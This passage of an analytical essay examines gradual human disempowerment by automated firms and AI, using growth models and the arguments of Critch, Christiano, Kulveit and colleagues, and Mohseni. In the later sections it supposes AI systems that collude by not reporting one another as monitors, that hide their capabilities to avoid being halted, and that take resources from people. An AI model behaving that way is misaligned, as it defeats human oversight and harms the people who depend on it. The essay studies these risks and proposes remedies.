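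Oversight may slow a firm's growth much more than payouts do. If a board's checks cut growth from 30% to 20% a year, an unsupervised rival that starts at the same size will hold 69% of their combined capital after ten years and 98% after fifty.

| Growth of the two firms | Faster firm's share after 10 years | After 50 years | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 18% | 54% | 70% | 131 years |
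| 25% and 20% | 60% | 89% | 54 years |
| 30% and 20% | 69% | 98% | 27 years |

The answer therefore depends on the size of the handicap. Christiano is right that modest payouts to owners would barely slow a firm down. Critch's argument holds only if the handicap is closer to the one in the bottom row, and he gave reasons to expect one but didn't estimate its size. The handicap could be large in a business where rivals make thousands of decisions an hour, and negligible in one that builds a factory every three years.

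Oversight can also pay for itself by preventing disasters. Suppose the unsupervised firm grows at 30% but, at the end of one year in ten, loses half its capital through a mistake that a board would have caught. Its long-run growth is about 21%, barely above the supervised firm's 20%. Critch's story is most plausible if the damage from unsupervised decisions falls on outsiders, because then the firm that causes it keeps growing.

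A falling share doesn't by itself make anyone poor. In the bottom row, the supervised firm would have about 9,100 times its original capital after fifty years, if growth that fast could last that long. But a falling share is a problem when people need things whose supply is fixed, such as farmland. If both sets of owners bid for the same farmland in proportion to their wealth, the supervised firm's owners could afford half of it at the start but only 2% after fifty years, so they might struggle to buy food however many robots they had.

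### An economy with no consumers

Alexander's loop of steel and robots resembles a model that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1937. In the model, each production process turns one set of goods into another over a period, and firms put everything they make back into production. Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a maximum rate of balanced growth, at which the stocks of all the goods that limit production grow at the same rate. The interest rate then equals the growth rate.

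For example, suppose that robots never wear out. Each year, a mining robot produces 2 tonnes of steel, and a building robot turns 15 tonnes of steel into two more robots. An economy with 100 robots and 150 tonnes of steel can assign 90 robots to mining and 10 to building. A year later it has 120 robots and 180 tonnes of steel, both 20% more than before, and can repeat the pattern on a larger scale. No other division does better for long, because with more builders the economy runs short of steel, and with more miners it produces steel faster than it can use it.

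Prices can sustain the same mix of mining and building. If a robot costs £1,000 and a tonne of steel costs £100, the owner of a mining robot ends the year with the robot and two tonnes of steel, worth £1,200 in total. A builder who spends £2,500 on a robot and 15 tonnes of steel ends the year with three robots, worth £3,000 in total. Both earn 20%, so neither has a reason to switch.

Firms in this model economy sell everything they make, even though there are no consumers, because investment can take the place of consumption for as long as firms keep expanding. The model is a counterexample to the common objection that automated firms would need customers with wages to buy their products.

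Von Neumann did include people, but he treated the food that workers eat as just another input to production. Suppose the robots need human mechanics, and that feeding the mechanics takes a tenth of all robots. The highest possible growth rate is then about 18.2%, and the economy needs farms to reach it. If somebody invents robots that repair themselves, the highest rate rises to 20%, and the fastest-growing economy has no farms.

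People can also get food by owning the robots. Owners who keep a tenth of their robots on the farms get the same 18.2% growth as before, but they are now giving up growth for food they want, and rivals who don't make that trade will slowly outgrow them. If owners put half their robots on the farms, growth falls to about 10.7%.

In an economy where a tenth of the robots farm and the rest make steel and more robots, automated firms produce mainly for one another. People can still own all of these firms and eat better every year. The fact that most trade is between automated firms is therefore weak evidence that people have lost control. It matters more whether the owners could move robots from making steel to farming if they wanted to.

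Von Neumann proved that the balanced path exists, but not that markets will find it. Prices can keep overshooting, as they did for the printer and ink makers. Economists later showed that, under fairly general conditions, anyone who wants the largest possible stock of goods at a distant date should spend most of the time close to von Neumann's path, but this result applies to a planner with perfect foresight. The model also assumes that land and ore never run out, so it can't represent the competition for resources that kills people at the end of Critch's story.

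### Who owns the firms?

Human shareholders can usually replace directors who refuse to pay them, or sell their shares to a raider who will replace the directors. As long as that remains true, a firm that reinvests everything does so because its owners are willing to wait for their money. A loop like Alexander's requires a firm whose owners can't get their money out, or one with no human owners.

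A founder could create such a firm by leaving a company to a trust with instructions only to expand it. Alexander considers a similar case, in which a philanthropist sets up an automated organisation to support mathematical research. He supposes that it accounts for 0.1% of the preferences guiding the economy, and expects the rest to stay human because the organisation would be only as powerful as the money it held. But a trust that started with 0.1% of all capital could increase its share. If its capital grew at 20% a year and everyone else's at 18%, it would own half of all capital after about 410 years, or after about 86 years if the rates were 30% and 20%. A tax, or a legal limit on how long a trust can last, could prevent this, and many legal systems have had such limits.

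Owners might also cause this themselves by relying on a proxy. Fund managers often compete on the value of their clients' shares, so they may favour companies that reinvest everything. One client can sell shares to someone else and buy food with the money. But if all clients tried to do so at once, they would find that the economy had built mines and robot factories instead of farms. The value of the shares would then be a poor guide to what their owners could consume.

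Most people own few shares, however, and live mainly on wages. If wages became a tiny fraction of income, as Restrepo expects once computing can do every kind of work, those people would have almost no influence on what firms produced, even if human shareholders controlled every firm.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments have served people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, people's votes and spending lose some of their force, and people also lose the protection of being needed.

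They distinguish two degrees of economic loss. In relative disempowerment, people may go on getting richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford what they need. The example of the supervised firm's owners, who had vast wealth but could afford only 2% of the farmland, shows how relative disempowerment could become absolute.

A government could tax automated firms and support everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden from one institution to another. People who lost their wages would depend on a government that no longer needed their labour or taxes, and they would have only their votes to influence it. Its leaders might still be generous, but they would risk less than before by giving people little support.

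Critics accept parts of this. A post called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that states may lose their incentive to look after citizens whose labour has no economic value. It says power would probably pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But it argues that there is little reason for them to lose power too, unless AI systems disobey them, a possibility it sets aside.

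This is a strong objection to the claim that *everyone* would lose control. If it is right, automated firms would produce for a few people, who might want palaces or armies, rather than mainly for one another. The result could be nearly as bad for everyone else, but the remedy would be different because the problem would be how those few people used their power.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has a partial reply. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with him, he thinks competition would create a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly aligned AI. Two rival groups of owners might each reinvest nearly everything for fear of the other, and consume very little of what their firms made. But they could make a treaty, and a few owners or governments should find that easier than thousands of companies would. Carl Shulman told Critch something similar in 2021. He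 argued that there were few leading powers, and that they had regulated companies and fought wars for much smaller reasons than human extinction. He expected them to act if their AI advisers honestly warned them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main cause of change and society as passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. People also respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could cause an upheaval before AI was capable of taking control. Jedlička calls this a social singularity.

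He is right that people would probably resist as automated firms took over the economy, which makes a smooth decline less likely. But their resistance might not succeed. Dockers who refuse to unload ships can stop a port only if the port needs dockers, so resistance may work well early on but badly once firms need fewer workers. Strikes could even lead firms to automate sooner.

### Bargaining with AI that does not need people

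Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, worked out when being useful to others is an advantage. Mutualism, a term from biology, is a relationship that benefits both partners. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI seeks its share for its own goals. The AI could represent a production web only if the web no longer answers to shareholders.

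AI also makes resources more useful to people. If it makes them five times as productive, people need only a fifth of the total to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them that fifth only if it would lose more by keeping it. Its possible loss has two parts, the share of its output that depends on people and the share that people could destroy or block if bargaining failed. For people to be better off than before AI, the two have to satisfy

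dependence + cost of conflict > share that people need.

Suppose that 15% of the AI's output depends on people, and that they could block another 10%. The total of 25% is more than the 20% they need, so there is a bargain that the AI prefers to conflict and that leaves people better off than before. If better robots reduce the share that depends on people to 5%, the total falls to 15% and no such bargain exists. The share that people could block may fall too, because a strike that cuts output by 10 units is a serious threat when the AI produces 100 units, but not when it produces 1,000.

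Even when a good bargain is possible, people may not get it. If people would lose half of their former welfare when bargaining broke down, an AI with all the bargaining power could hold them to the remaining half, as long as this was enough to keep them working. People who can replace one another do worse still, because they undercut each other until each accepts what they would have had without a bargain. Only those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips, keep their leverage. Mohseni therefore expects a small group to hold out longest, a view close to that of the critics of gradual disempowerment.

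Mohseni compares people to American horses and mules, whose numbers collapsed after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But unlike horses, which never owned the farms or made the laws, people start out owning every firm. Mohseni answers that property rights need somebody to enforce them. If AI systems enforce those rights, people are safe only if the systems care about people or have built-in limits on what they can do.

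Once the AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, their welfare depends on how much it cares. Let α be the weight that it gives to human welfare, with 1 − α on its own output. Let C be its output per unit of resources, x the share people need and b their welfare before AI, which the model sets at 0.63. People can be better off than before only if α exceeds

Cx / (Cx + b).

With x at 0.2, the minimum is 24% when C is 1, 76% when C is 10 and 97% when C is 100. The exact figures depend on the units for output and welfare, so only the trend means much. A more capable AI gives up more by leaving resources to people, so it has to care more about them to do so.

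The trend also depends on the AI having goals that no amount of resources could satisfy. An AI that needed only a fixed amount would have little reason to take people's land. Whether automated firms would have such unlimited goals is therefore as important as how capable they are. They would if they were instructed to grow for ever, but not if they stopped when their shareholders had enough. The trend also assumes that AI wouldn't make people's resources more productive as quickly as it improved its own output. If it did, x would fall as C rose, and the minimum would stay the same.

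### Selection among AI systems

Mohseni also asks whether AI systems that care about people would survive competition from those that don't. Suppose systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Caring systems leave 20% of theirs to people and uncaring ones leave nothing, so the uncaring ones spread faster unless something holds them back. If monitors have a 50% chance of catching an uncaring system and take half of its resources when they do, it loses 25% on average. That is more than the 20% caring systems give up, so uncaring systems die out. If the chance of being caught falls to 30%, the average loss is 15%, and uncaring systems take over.

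The result changes if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, because uncaring systems don't report one another. With the original figures, monitoring works only while fewer than a fifth of the systems are uncaring. Above that share, too few honest monitors remain to stop the uncaring systems from spreading through the rest of the population.

These penalties would apply to automated firms too, and they need not come from the law. Mohseni counts customers who leave and developers who withdraw a system as sanctions. Market selection could therefore protect people as long as they still bought enough that losing their business would hurt firms financially. In a production web whose firms sold mainly to one another, a boycott by people would cost those firms very little.

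### Proposed remedies

Christiano's priority was to build AI systems that follow their owners' wishes and tell them honestly what is going on. A board with an AI manager like this could meet less often without losing control, so oversight would take less time. Better alignment would therefore weaken Critch's argument even if competition stayed just as fierce, but it would not directly help people who own no shares.

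Critch wanted AI systems that strongly oppose the marginalisation of humanity. He also wanted less competitive pressure and more cooperation between firms, but left open how much pressure would be tolerable in each industry. A government could require every firm to keep its board's checks, which would remove the disadvantage at home because all firms would grow at 20%. But firms in a country without the rule could still grow at 30%, so the rule would need international agreement or trade barriers. Letting rivals agree on the checks would be riskier, since they might also agree on prices.

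Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI, giving people stronger means to exert influence, and researching how to keep whole economies and governments aligned with human interests. Their specific suggestions include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on the revenue that AI generates.

A tax could also slow the growth of firms that serve no one. In the example with payouts, taking a tenth of the earnings of firms that pay out nothing would cut their growth from 20% to 18% and close the gap. Where lack of oversight raises growth from 20% to 30%, the tax would have to take a third of earnings. The revenue could support people without shares, if the government could still tax firms that used their own currencies.

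Alexander suggested that governments or charities could give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. He thought this would be very good for people at first, but that companies might later find ways round any law that kept their share price down. The shares would also need voting rights, or some other power to demand dividends, because people can't buy food with shares in a firm that never pays out.

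Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI still depends on human labour, chips and power, and preserving people's ability to penalise it. Penalties for systems that don't care about people should at least match what those systems gain, and the monitors should come from outside the population they watch. He also warns against basing the decision whether to halt AI development on capability alone, because a capable system would then have a reason to hide its abilities, even if it cared about people.

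An AI that will soon be much stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so people may halt its development even when both sides would gain from continuing. A binding commitment could prevent that, but people have to secure it while they can still halt development. For automated firms, this would mean settling shareholders' rights to dividends, and citizens' claims to a share of them, before the firms can do without either group.
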